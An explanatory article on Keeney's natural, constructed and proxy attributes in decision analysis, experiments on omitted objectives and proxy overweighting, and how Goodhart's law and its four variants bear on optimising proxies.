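# Natural, constructed and proxy attributes in decision analysis, and Goodhart's law

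## Objectives and the three kinds of attribute

Decision analysis is a branch of operations research that helps people choose among courses of action when outcomes are uncertain or their objectives conflict. An analyst works with the decision-maker to write down the objectives, estimates how each course of action would turn out, and compares the results. Much of this depends on measurement. To compare two sites for a nuclear plant on "public health", for example, the analyst has to pick a quantity to measure, and that choice can determine which site ranks higher.

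Ralph Keeney has worked on that problem since the 1970s. He earned a doctorate in operations research at MIT in 1969, and in 1976 he and Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a prize-winning book on choices that involve several goals. INFORMS, the field's professional society, credits him with founding the area of value-focused thinking with a 1988 article, and regards his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* as its seminal work. The approach starts from what the decision maker values and then looks for courses of action, whereas standard decision analysis starts from the options already available.

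Keeney sorts the measures used in decision analysis into natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A proxy attribute measures what people care about only indirectly. Goodhart's law also concerns the relationship between a measure and its goal. It is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

### Means and fundamental objectives

In decision analysis, an objective is something a decision maker wants to achieve, stated with a direction, such as "minimise loss of life" or "maximise profit". Alternatives are the courses of action open to the decision maker. A fundamental objective matters for its own sake within the decision at hand, while a means objective matters only because it helps to achieve another objective.

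In Keeney's example, the United States Environmental Protection Agency might aim to minimise carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, the population's exposure to it, or its effects on health. These objectives form a chain, since lower emissions reduce concentrations, which reduces exposure and therefore illness. To find where an objective sits on such a chain, the analyst asks, "Why is this objective important?" If the answer is another objective (emissions matter because they raise concentrations), the first is a means to it. If the objective matters in itself, or serves the broadest aims of the person or organisation, it is a candidate for a fundamental objective.

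Keeney, Sarin and Winkler (1984), in *Analysis of Alternative National Ambient Carbon Monoxide Standards*, built a risk assessment model that relates adverse health effects to different possible standards, using data and expert judgement. An ambient standard caps a pollutant's concentration in outdoor air, which is in the middle of this chain, so the model had to supply the remaining links.

Asking why an objective matters sometimes reveals that it is part of a broader objective rather than a means to it. For example, reducing child casualties in car accidents matters because it is part of reducing all casualties in car accidents. Keeney shows the two relations in separate diagrams, using a hierarchy for parts and wholes and a network for means and ends.

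Going further along the chain usually helps, because the agency has more ways to reduce health effects than to reduce emissions, and cutting emissions remains one of them. But an analyst could also go past health to the quality of people's lives, and further still. *Value-Focused Thinking* gives two main tests for where to stop. A fundamental objective should be essential, meaning that the alternatives under consideration affect it, and controllable, meaning that the decision includes all the decision maker's ways of influencing it. For someone choosing what to eat for dinner, quality of life is essential because the choice affects it, but it is not controllable because most of the ways they could influence it have nothing to do with dinner. The right stopping point therefore depends on the decision, and one decision's fundamental objective can be a means objective in another.

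### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

An attribute is a scale that measures how far an alternative achieves an objective. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, describe a choice among m alternatives with n attributes, where x(i, j) is the score of alternative i on attribute j. The analysis represents alternative i only by the list x(i, 1), x(i, 2), ..., x(i, n), so choosing between two alternatives means comparing two lists, and anything that no attribute records cannot affect the choice. When the outcome is uncertain, a probability distribution over lists replaces the single list. Bell and colleagues point out that the attributes "are not given a priori", so the analysts have to come up with them.

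A natural attribute is a scale in general use, with a common interpretation, that measures the objective directly. Dollars are a natural attribute for cost.

A constructed attribute is a scale with described levels that analysts make for a particular decision, to measure an objective directly where no natural scale exists. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, give an example from the choice of a site for an industrial plant in Brazil. The client cared about the availability of skilled labour, which has no standard unit, so the analysts wrote a set of labels for its levels. At the best level, similar plants in the region already provide a wide pool of skilled workers, and at the worst, the company will have to train all its new employees.

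A proxy attribute is a scale that is related to the objective but does not measure it directly. For example, the concentration of pollutants in the air is a proxy for public health. It is cheap to monitor and rises and falls with illness, but it does not show who is ill.

A scale that measures the objective itself is a natural attribute if it was already in general use before the decision came up, and a constructed attribute if it was made for the decision. A scale that doesn't measure the objective itself is a proxy, whether it was already in use or made for the decision.

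### Where the distinction came from

The vocabulary goes back at least to the mid-1970s and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. The institute studied problems shared by industrial societies in East and West, such as energy and water. Raiffa was its first director, and Keeney worked there from 1974 to 1976, according to the foreword of Bell and colleagues' volume.

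In *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, Baecher (1975), a researcher at the institute, wrote up its discussions of where to put nuclear facilities. Baecher calls an attribute natural if it "follows immediately from the objective". For the objective "minimize waste heat dispersed into receiving waters", the natural attribute is the amount of heat dispersed. A proxy correlates with performance on the objective but is not a natural measure of it. Baecher gives the example above of pollutant concentration, which pollution studies often use in place of the rate of illness because it is easier to measure. Where analysts can find neither a natural attribute nor a proxy, they must use what Baecher calls a subjective index. For instance, to score development plans on how many options they leave open for the future, the analyst gives 0 to the least flexible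 plan, 1 to the most flexible, and values in between to the rest.

Although subjective attributes were a last resort, Baecher's chart for the siting study uses them for five of its eight objectives, including ecological disruption, aesthetic impact and political risk.

It is hard to say who first used the terms. Baecher presents the paper as a summary of discussions and cites Keeney, by personal communication, on one point about natural attributes. In the same year, Raiffa and Keeney (1975) put the manuscript of their forthcoming book into limited circulation at the institute, in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The terms were most likely in common use there. The book, published in 1976, discusses proxies and became the reference point for later work on them. For example, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for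 Proxy Attributes*, define a proxy as "an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective" and immediately refer to Keeney and Raiffa.

By 1992 the constructed attribute had replaced the subjective index. The chapter on measurement in *Value-Focused Thinking* has separate sections on the types of attribute, developing constructed attributes and using proxies. The two kinds of scale also differ in substance. Baecher's flexibility index runs from the worst plan on the list to the best, so a plan's score depends on which other plans are listed. If a much worse plan is added, the plan that scored zero now scores higher. The labour scale from Brazil describes each level in words, so a second analyst could apply it to a site that nobody had thought of when it was written. That gives constructed attributes a better claim to measure something directly, and it may explain why later authors generally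 prefer them to proxies, whereas Baecher turned to a proxy first.

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) contains a decision model for choosing among the three kinds and describes five properties that any good attribute should have. Keeney and Gregory complained that people typically put too little thought into the choice.

### The same scale can be natural or proxy

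Tonnes of carbon monoxide emitted is a natural attribute for the objective "minimise emissions" but a proxy for "minimise health effects", even though the scale and the instruments used to measure it are the same. Whether an attribute is natural or proxy depends on both the scale and the objective, so rewriting the objective can change the classification.

An agency can easily lose sight of a proxy if it rewrites its objective to match. Suppose it cares about health but can only measure tonnes of emissions, so it writes down "minimise emissions" as its objective. Tonnes are now a natural attribute, and a reviewer who checks the attribute against the stated objective will find nothing wrong. Yet cutting a tonne on a remote motorway counts for as much as cutting a tonne outside a school, and keeping people away from the gas without reducing it counts for nothing.

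An early list of objectives in Baecher's siting study included "minimize individual exposure to radiation". Dose is a natural attribute for that objective, but Baecher considered why exposure mattered and classed dose as a proxy for illness and death. This was partly for two practical reasons. People need training to understand what a dose means, and their preferences over doses change as scientists learn more about the effects of radiation, as shifts in national standards had shown. Baecher thought preferences about illness and death had probably changed much less.

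The third reason concerns how the burden measure then in use combined exposures. It added r, the yearly exposure from a plant's steady release, to the expected value of c, the uncertain dose from a possible accident. Baecher argued that the two lead to illness and death in different ways, and that a decision maker may not regard a statistical death from slow exposure as equivalent to an actual death in an accident. Even without that difference, if u is the decision maker's utility function (a numerical scale of preference), the expected value of u(r + c) does not in general equal u(r + the expected value of c). The sum is justified only if illness and death are different amounts of one thing and utility is linear in it. Baecher recommended first asking people about illness and death, then linking those to exposure with probabilistic functions, and only then combining steady and accidental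 releases.

An analyst can guard against a hidden proxy by asking Keeney's question, why the objective matters, before classifying the attribute. Baecher's term for an attribute that passes this test is "basic". A basic attribute is a natural attribute of a basic objective, one near the top of the hierarchy, where objectives concern fundamental human values. Baecher's own example of a natural attribute, the heat dispersed into receiving waters, looks doubtful by that standard, because waste heat presumably matters for its effect on life in the water.

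The question cannot settle every case, though. If an agency has power only over exhaust emissions, "minimise emissions" may be the right objective for its decision, and tonnes emitted a genuine natural attribute. Another agency might use the same objective and scale because it has replaced a hard objective with an easy one without saying so. To tell the two apart, we need to know what the decision maker can do and what its purpose is, because the scale doesn't show either.

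### A natural attribute still carries a value judgement

For the objective "minimise loss of life", the number of deaths is clearly a natural attribute, and so is the number of expected years of life lost. In Keeney's example, a ten-year-old who dies loses 66 expected years and an eighty-year-old loses 6. An analyst who counts deaths treats the two deaths as equally important to prevent, but one who counts years treats the child's as eleven times as important.

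The choice of attribute can reverse a decision. For example, one safety programme might save a single ten-year-old while another, at the same cost, would save ten people aged eighty. An analyst who counts deaths prevented would prefer the second, by ten to one, but an analyst who counts years of life saved would prefer the first, by 66 to 60. Both could truthfully report that they used a natural attribute for the stated objective. In 1975, Baecher cited Keeney for the point that statistical deaths and life expectancy both seem natural for a health objective but "yield non-equivalent scales".

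Choosing an attribute for "minimise loss of life" involves an ethical decision about the young and the old, although the step looks routine. It can fairly be said that the objective was vague to begin with and the attribute only completes it. Keeney and Gregory hold something close to this view, since for them attributes clarify what each objective means. But the ethical decision still affects the rest of the analysis. In Keeney's example of a well-formed tradeoff, cutting costs by five million dollars is as desirable as cutting casualties by one. With casualties as the unit, that rate is the same at every age, whether or not anybody intended it. An analyst who wants to make this judgement explicit can split the objective by age group, count each group separately, and ask the decision maker for the tradeoff between them.

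### Three kinds, or two distinctions

Franco and Montibeller later classified attributes along two dimensions, citing Keeney's book and the 2005 paper in support. An attribute can measure the objective directly or by proxy, and its scale can be natural or constructed. In principle, this gives four combinations, whereas Keeney has three kinds.

Under their definitions, however, natural and constructed attributes both measure the concern "directly", so a proxy can be neither, and the four boxes reduce to three. They name only the direct-natural and direct-constructed combinations. Filling the other two boxes requires dropping directness from the definitions of the scale types and letting "natural" mean only that the scale is in general use and everybody reads it the same way. Their own proxy is natural in this looser sense. The client in Brazil worried about whether a site would get planning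 permission, and the attribute was the number of months the application would take. Everyone knows what a month is, but the number of months is only an indirect measure of the concern, because a slow application can still be approved. A purpose-made rating of how friendly the local planning office seemed would be a constructed proxy.

Months, tonnes and dollars all feel objective, so an analyst choosing among three labels may call a scale "natural" because its unit is standard, without checking that it measures the right thing. Asking separately whether the unit is standard and whether the scale measures the objective directly makes this mistake less likely, though it doesn't change which scales measure the objective.

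Franco and Montibeller also define a proxy more precisely than most, as an attribute that measures an objective by assessing how far an alternative achieves an associated objective. Every proxy is then a direct measure of something else, as tonnes are of emissions and months are of speedy approval, so rewriting the objective can always make a proxy look natural. The definition also gives the analyst a specific link to examine, between the objective the scale measures and the one the decision maker has in mind.

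## How to choose an attribute, and how proxies distort judgement

### Starting with the list of objectives

An analyst can choose attributes only for objectives that somebody has written down. If a student comparing summer internships forgets to list living near her family as an objective, no attribute records location, and two internships that differ only in location look the same.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out. In three studies they asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 possible objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones. Finally, the students matched the objectives they had listed to the ones they had ticked. A ticked objective with no match counted as missed. The average results per student were:

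| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Every group missed slightly more than half of its objectives. The internship students did no better than the others, although they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it.

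The students missed some important objectives. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had not listed their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, and their missed objectives averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

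To check whether students would endorse any plausible objective on a list, the researchers added an invented one, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It averaged only 2.9, so they were not rating everything highly. The students may have missed more objectives than were counted, because the matching was generous. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts, which then counted as an objective listed unaided.

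Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, which the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend the written results. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Only one executive had mentioned any objective concerning society. The 36% depends partly on the number of interviews, because each new interview can lengthen the list. But the managers agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted to achieve.

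Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these omissions make decisions worse. Forgetting an objective does no harm if the alternatives perform equally well on it, or if the alternative that is best on the other objectives is also best on this one. Still, it would be surprising if people could often forget their most important objective without making worse decisions.

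In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, the same researchers (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in one way or another that their thinking had been too narrow, and 36% that they had not thought hard enough. A manager planning a factory, for example, might consider only short-term concerns such as construction time, cost and regulatory hurdles, and overlook the option of expanding later. In the experiments that followed, giving people the names of categories to fill in helped them list more objectives of the same quality, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to find more.

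A language model might also suggest objectives. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert took six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a policy, on subjects such as evacuating large buildings. They gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, two prompts for each subject. The first just asked for objectives, while the second also explained what makes a good set and asked for fundamental objectives rather than means. They scored all twelve lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, using the published objectives as a benchmark, and researchers from the original studies reviewed the scores.

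Most of the objectives were usable individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists were much weaker, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Most had 20 objectives, yet both lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to emergency responders. Many of the objectives were means objectives, even when the prompt had ruled these out, and the detailed prompt improved only 15 of 54 scores. Keeney, whose work on evacuation was one of the six studies, commented in March 2025 that both evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create", but would not use either in a quality analysis because only fundamental objectives should be used to evaluate alternatives.

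The researchers got better results in two of the cases by adding advice on how to think of objectives and then criticising the model's first attempt. Each list shrank to six objectives with much less overlap. Completeness hardly changed, rising from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and falling from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. The criticism also required an expert in decision analysis, which a layman using a chatbot wouldn't have.

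Simon and Siebert tried some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, and found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, though Gemini's lists were shorter. Developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would produce. Simon and Siebert's recommended procedure depends less on the model. They advise people to brainstorm before seeing the model's list, so that it doesn't anchor them, and then to merge the two lists and remove the means objectives.

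Removing means objectives from the list also matters for measurement, because a means objective can be a proxy for another objective. One of GPT-4o Mini's objectives for automated driving was to minimise response time, which is only a proxy for safety. If safety is also on the list, the analysis counts part of it twice.

### Five properties of a good attribute

Keeney and Gregory's complaint that people put too little thought into attributes has some support. Zamanifar and Hartmann (2021), in *A prescriptive framework for recommending decision attributes of infrastructure disaster recovery problems*, cite observations of three engineering design workshops in which experts spent less than 8% of their time identifying criteria. In their own field, planning the repair of transport networks after disasters, researchers explained how they structured the problem or selected attributes in only 22.5%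 of studies.

According to Keeney and Gregory, a good attribute is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Franco and Montibeller briefly define each property.

An attribute is unambiguous if there is a clear relationship between what happens and how the attribute describes it. A scale of "good", "fair" and "poor" for the supply of skilled labour is ambiguous, because two analysts who agree on every fact about a site could still label it differently.

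A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of consequences that the alternatives could have. Even at the worst level of the labour scale from Brazil, the company can find people to train, so the scale would have no level for a site so remote that too few people would apply for the jobs. The end points also affect tradeoffs, since people judge an attribute's importance partly by the difference between its worst and best levels.

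A direct attribute describes the consequences the decision maker cares about. The Brazilian client's proxy for planning permission is not direct, because a quick refusal scores better on it than a slow approval.

An attribute is operational only if analysts can get the information it requires in practice and decision makers can use it to make tradeoffs. The number of illnesses a plant will cause over fifty years describes the plant's effect on health directly, but it is no use if nobody can estimate it.

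Finally, an attribute is understandable if decision makers can grasp what its levels and tradeoffs mean and explain them to others. Baecher pointed out that radiation dose fails this test for most people. An official who doesn't know what a given dose does to a person can't sensibly say how much money to spend on avoiding it.

Directness is the only one of these five properties that a proxy lacks by definition. Tonnes of carbon monoxide, for example, are unambiguous and easy to understand, an agency can estimate them, and the scale covers any amount. This makes proxies attractive, and an analyst who chooses one usually gives up directness to get a number that is available.

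Even if every attribute is comprehensive, meaning that it covers the possible outcomes for its objective, the set of objectives may be incomplete because it leaves out one that matters. The student choosing an internship could have excellent attributes for pay, training and prestige, and still have none for being near her family. Zamanifar and Hartmann found that, with one exception, earlier writers had not clearly separated the properties of single attributes from those of sets. In their framework, the analyst checks each attribute for seven properties, then checks the whole set for completeness, conciseness and double counting. An analyst who applied only Keeney and Gregory's five properties would not catch any of the omissions that Bond and colleagues found.

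### Choosing among the three kinds

Franco and Montibeller recommend Keeney and Gregory's decision model for choosing a kind of attribute, and give some brief advice of their own, which amounts to this order:

1. Look for a natural attribute, and use it if it gives the decision makers a clear way to assess the alternatives.
2. If there isn't one, construct a scale that measures the objective directly.
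3. If that doesn't work either, split the objective into parts that have direct attributes, but not into too many.
4. Use a proxy if none of this is possible.

Constructed attributes therefore rank above proxies, the reverse of Baecher's 1975 sequence. To construct a scale, the analyst has to describe each level and then find out where every alternative falls. A proxy saves the analyst this effort, but the decision maker then has to work out what the proxy implies for the objective.

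Franco and Montibeller say only that a direct attribute is "usually" better. Zamanifar and Hartmann treat directness as one consideration among several. Their framework first discards any attribute that is irrelevant to the objective, takes unreasonable effort to measure, or fails to distinguish between the alternatives. It then scores the rest using weights derived from the judgements of six academic specialists. Out of 100 points, 36.56 are for representing the essential characteristics of the system, 27.44 for directness, 20.68 for being understandable and 15.32 for certainty of measurement.

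An attribute with no points for directness can still score almost 73, so a familiar and reliable proxy can score higher than a vague constructed scale. Choosing the proxy seems sensible after an earthquake, when there may be no time to develop a better measure. But the choice is safe only if the decision maker can interpret the proxy correctly, which Keeney and Raiffa doubted.

### Why people misjudge proxies

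Suppose an official is choosing a pollution policy. Let c be the cost of the policy and y the number of people who fall ill under it. The official's utility function, u(c, y), gives a value to every combination of the two. Now suppose the analyst describes each policy by its cost and its emissions, z, and asks the official to value those combinations instead. If p(y | z) is the probability of y illnesses when emissions are z, the correct value is

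v(c, z) = Σ p(y | z) × u(c, y),

where the sum runs over every possible number of illnesses. To answer correctly, the official has to know how likely each number of illnesses is at each level of emissions, judge how bad each would be, and average the results. Keeney and Raiffa argued in 1976 that inferences of this kind may be too complex for people to make consistently, in which case the preferences they state over proxies will be biased.

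Fischer and colleagues tested the claim in an experiment on pollution control. Each participant made two sets of assessments, one over cost and pollution-related illness and the other over cost and emissions. The first set showed how the participant valued health against money. From this and the relationship between emissions and illness, the researchers could work out what the second set should have been if the participant was consistent. They could therefore detect a bias without deciding how much anyone ought to care about health.

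Nearly all the participants gave emissions too much weight. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it substantially reduced expected utility, measured by the participants' own preferences over cost and illness. They would have spent more on cutting emissions than the expected health benefit justified.

The researchers compared three explanations, which they called the best guess, worst case and relative importance models. The data strongly favoured the relative importance model, in which people turn a general attitude, such as "health matters about as much as cost", into a weight without working out how much money they would give up to cut emissions by a certain amount.

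A made-up example shows how this inflates the proxy's weight. Suppose illness could range from 0 to 1,000 cases, and the official values eliminating all 1,000 as much as saving the whole budget. Cost and illness should then have equal weight. But emissions are only one cause of illness, and moving from the dirtiest policy to the cleanest reduces the expected number of cases from 700 to 300. If every case is equally bad, that move is worth 40% of the budget, so emissions should have 40% of the weight of cost. An official who gives emissions the same weight as cost, thinking "health matters as much as cost", overweights them by a factor of two and a half.

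If people give a proxy the same weight as its objective, any error will be towards overweighting the proxy. An average of possible outcomes can't be better than the best of them or worse than the worst, so going from the worst to the best level of the proxy can't be worth more than going from the worst to the best level of the objective, and it is worth less whenever the proxy is an imperfect guide. This may be why the bias was almost universal. It also means that people will overweight weaker proxies more, unless they notice the weakness and adjust for it.

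Fischer and colleagues studied only one type of decision, and participants in an experiment have less reason to think carefully than an official with a real budget. But the participants compared only two attributes and had been asked about illness directly. Officials often have many more attributes to compare, and may never state their preferences over the objective.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

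The formula for v(c, z) also suggests a remedy. The analyst asks the official only about cost and illness, which gives u(c, y). People who study pollution and health then estimate p(y | z), and the analyst calculates the average of u(c, y) over those probabilities. The proxy still serves as evidence about the objective, but nobody has to judge how much a tonne of carbon monoxide matters. Baecher recommended a similar method for radiation.

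This also keeps judgements of value apart from judgements of fact. If new medical research shows that the gas is more harmful than people thought, the analyst can update p(y | z) without questioning the official again. If two officials disagree about a standard, they can find out whether they disagree about the importance of health or about the effects of the gas.

The same approach could apply to the planning application in Brazil. The attribute would be whether the company gets permission. The expected processing time and the local authority's past decisions would be evidence about the probability of getting it. If the company also cares about delay, reducing it is a separate objective.

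The approach extends to choices with many attributes and several objectives. Someone buying a car might see figures for engine size, weight and price, but care about safety, enjoyment and cost. Engine size may add to enjoyment and also to running costs. In a simple linear version, let k(i) be the importance of objective i, and b(i, j) the effect of one unit of attribute j on that objective. The correct weight for attribute j is then

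w(j) = Σ k(i) × b(i, j),

summed over all the objectives. A buyer who weights engine size directly has to do this sum by intuition.

In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006) used simulation to compare two methods. In the first, the decision maker weights the attributes directly. In the second, she predicts how well each alternative does on her objectives, then states her preferences over the objectives. The second method produced less error, except when there were few attributes and objectives.

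The exception makes sense because the two-step method requires more judgements, and each can be wrong. With three attributes and three objectives, the buyer has to estimate up to nine effects and three importance weights, but only three weights if she judges the attributes directly. However, the exception seems to conflict with the pollution experiment, in which people made large errors with only two attributes. The most likely explanation is that the two studies involved different kinds of error. If the simulated errors were mostly random, they would not have included the consistent overweighting that Fischer and colleagues observed. For a small decision with an important proxy, the experiment is probably the better guide, because it involved real people making this kind of judgement. The simulation adds a reason to use two steps in larger decisions, even when people have no consistent bias.

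The remedy is only as good as the estimate of how the proxy relates to the objective. Different policies may need different estimates, because the harm from a tonne of emissions depends on where it is emitted. Sometimes the evidence is so thin that experts can offer only a wide range. An official who weights emissions directly still faces that uncertainty, because any weight implies some belief about how much illness a tonne causes. Experts can't correct that belief if the official never states it.

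## How far the framework foresees Goodhart's law

### Goodhart's observation

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply as an intermediate step towards controlling inflation, which they could influence only indirectly. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and a boom and bust in house prices, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes these events in an account that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

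At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a relationship of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than theory. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies Goodhart's paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first, while studying how people exploit the metrics that others use to judge them.

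Goodhart stated his law 17 years before Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* appeared, and in the same year that Baecher wrote up the IIASA discussions of proxies. The book therefore can't have anticipated the law. At most, it anticipated the later discussion of what happens when AI systems optimise proxies.

### The argument in three premises

Goodhart offered an observation, not an argument. Applied to decisions, the argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

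1. A proxy tracks its objective through a link that holds only under certain conditions.
2. Choosing by the proxy favours alternatives for which the link fails, because they can score well without achieving the objective.
3. The more optimisation pressure there is, meaning the more widely and the harder someone searches for a high score, the more of these alternatives they will find.

Therefore, the objective suffers when people optimise the proxy hard. This argument is a reconstruction, since neither Keeney nor Goodhart put it in this form.

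Keeney accepts that the link is conditional, since his distinction between means and fundamental objectives depends on that. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he observes that people developing air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked stakeholders what they valued, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

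He also gives examples in which basing a decision on a means damages the end. Keeney (2021) describes a company whose expensive, high-quality consumer product lost sales in a recession. A marketing study found that the lost customers had left because of the price, so the division manager decided to cut production costs. Sales stabilised for six months and then fell again, because the product's quality had declined and the remaining customers, who had never cared much about price, were leaving. Within a year the company could no longer sustain production.

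Lower costs were a means to higher profits, but only as long as quality held up. Keeney concludes instead that the manager defined the decision too narrowly and should have asked how to make the product more profitable, which would have brought in options such as advertising or even a higher price. This is good advice about one bad choice, but it doesn't include the general claim that selecting on a proxy tends to pick out the cases where the proxy is wrong, so Keeney has only part of premise 2.

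The framework does not consider optimisation pressure. Keeney's usual decision maker is sincere and compares a handful of alternatives. Among four possible sites for a plant, there may be none that scores well on an attribute without meeting the underlying objective, and the decision maker would want to know about any such site and could reject it. Goodhart's central banks, by contrast, regulated people who had an incentive to adjust their behaviour to the target. Goodhart adds that the authorities themselves may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

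### Inventing alternatives

One possible objection is that Keeney does not take the alternatives as fixed. He counts generating better ones among the greatest benefits of his approach. *Value-Focused Thinking* advises people to look for alternatives that would maximise each objective separately, and then each pair of objectives. In *Value-Focused Brainstorming*, participants use a list of objectives to come up with ideas, such as ways to evacuate people from buildings in an emergency. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five empirical studies that tested different ways of prompting people to do this.

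This advice would add optimisation pressure when the attribute is a proxy. If an agency asks its staff which plan would most reduce carbon monoxide readings at its monitoring stations, somebody may suggest rerouting traffic around the stations. Nobody would have proposed that plan if the agency had only compared existing options.

The objection is partly right. Keeney's method widens the search, and his advice includes no warning about proxies. But he tells people to maximise their objectives, not their attributes. Staff asked how to prevent illness would have no reason to think of the monitoring stations. The extreme alternatives are also only a starting point, since the decision maker still has to compare them on every objective. The danger arises mainly when the proxy has already replaced the objective on the list. Even then, a group of people will produce perhaps dozens of ideas, whereas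 an automated search could try millions.

### Four variants on the carbon monoxide chain

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal. All four can occur in the chain from carbon monoxide emissions to illness. Suppose the agency wants to reduce illness but judges its policies by the concentration of the gas at monitoring stations.

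In the regressional variant, selecting for a good score also selects for lucky errors. If the agency compares cities by one winter's readings and copies the best performer, it will probably copy a city that had windy weather as well as a good policy. Any inexact measure unavoidably has this problem. Keeney's framework can handle it if the analyst treats the proxy as evidence of illness, as Baecher recommended for radiation. A sound estimate of illness given the reading already allows for the weather.

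In the extremal variant, extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between proxy and objective no longer holds. The analyst may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary data, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Illness might fall steadily with pollutant concentration over the range that researchers have studied. But a city could get close to zero only by taking nearly every engine off the road, including ambulances, and more people might then die even as the readings improved. The analyst can include this information in the estimated probability of illness at each level of the proxy, but the framework gives no particular reason to distrust that estimate at the extremes. Keeney and Gregory's requirement that an attribute be comprehensive ensures that the scale covers extreme outcomes, but doesn't address whether a proxy still tracks its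 objective there.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the objective. Cities with little carbon monoxide may be healthier partly because they have little traffic, and so less soot and fewer crashes. If the regulator requires a device that removes only carbon monoxide from exhaust, readings will fall to the level of a low-traffic city, but the soot and crashes will remain. The regulator could also lower readings more crudely, by putting a fan next to each monitor. The framework covers this variant best, because an analyst who draws a means-ends network has to work out how each action affects each objective. Manheim recommends much the same exercise and calls it "causal forethought".

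The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. A factory owner who knows when the agency takes its readings can burn fuel at other times. Rewards can have similar effects. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Keeney's framework hardly covers people who exploit a measure. *Value-Focused Thinking* has a chapter on decisions with several parties, but it is about finding out what others want and negotiating with them. None of Keeney and Gregory's five properties concerns manipulation. Manheim, by contrast, includes resistance to corruption among the properties of a good metric and suggests "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it.

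According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the importance of these effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. This is premise 3, and it is why they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

### Disappointing, useless or harmful

The conclusion that the objective "suffers" is ambiguous. It could mean that the result is worse than the proxy suggested, or worse than it would have been with less optimisation. One can be true without the other, as a simple calculation shows.

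Let G be the goal, ξ the error, and M = G + ξ the proxy. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then the expected value of the goal for an alternative that scores m is

E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m/2.

A proxy score of 4 therefore predicts a goal value of 2, with the other 2 points expected to be error. This gap grows as the decision maker searches more alternatives. The best of four random alternatives has an average proxy score of 1.46 and an expected goal value of 0.73, while the best of a thousand has an average score of 4.58 and an expected goal value of 2.29. The decision maker is more disappointed in the second case but also much better off. John Maxwell, quoted in *Constructing Goodhart*, concludes more generally that if the error is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, it is still best to maximise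 the proxy.

Treating the proxy as evidence can also improve the analyst's choice when scores differ in reliability. If every score is equally reliable, halving them all leaves the ranking unchanged. But if one alternative scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, their expected values on the goal are 2 and 2.4, so the lower-scoring alternative is the better choice.

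All this assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become less likely. In one example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error has an exponential distribution, selecting harder on the proxy improves the goal up to a point and then makes no difference, which they call the weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, the goal first improves and then falls sharply, which is the strong version.

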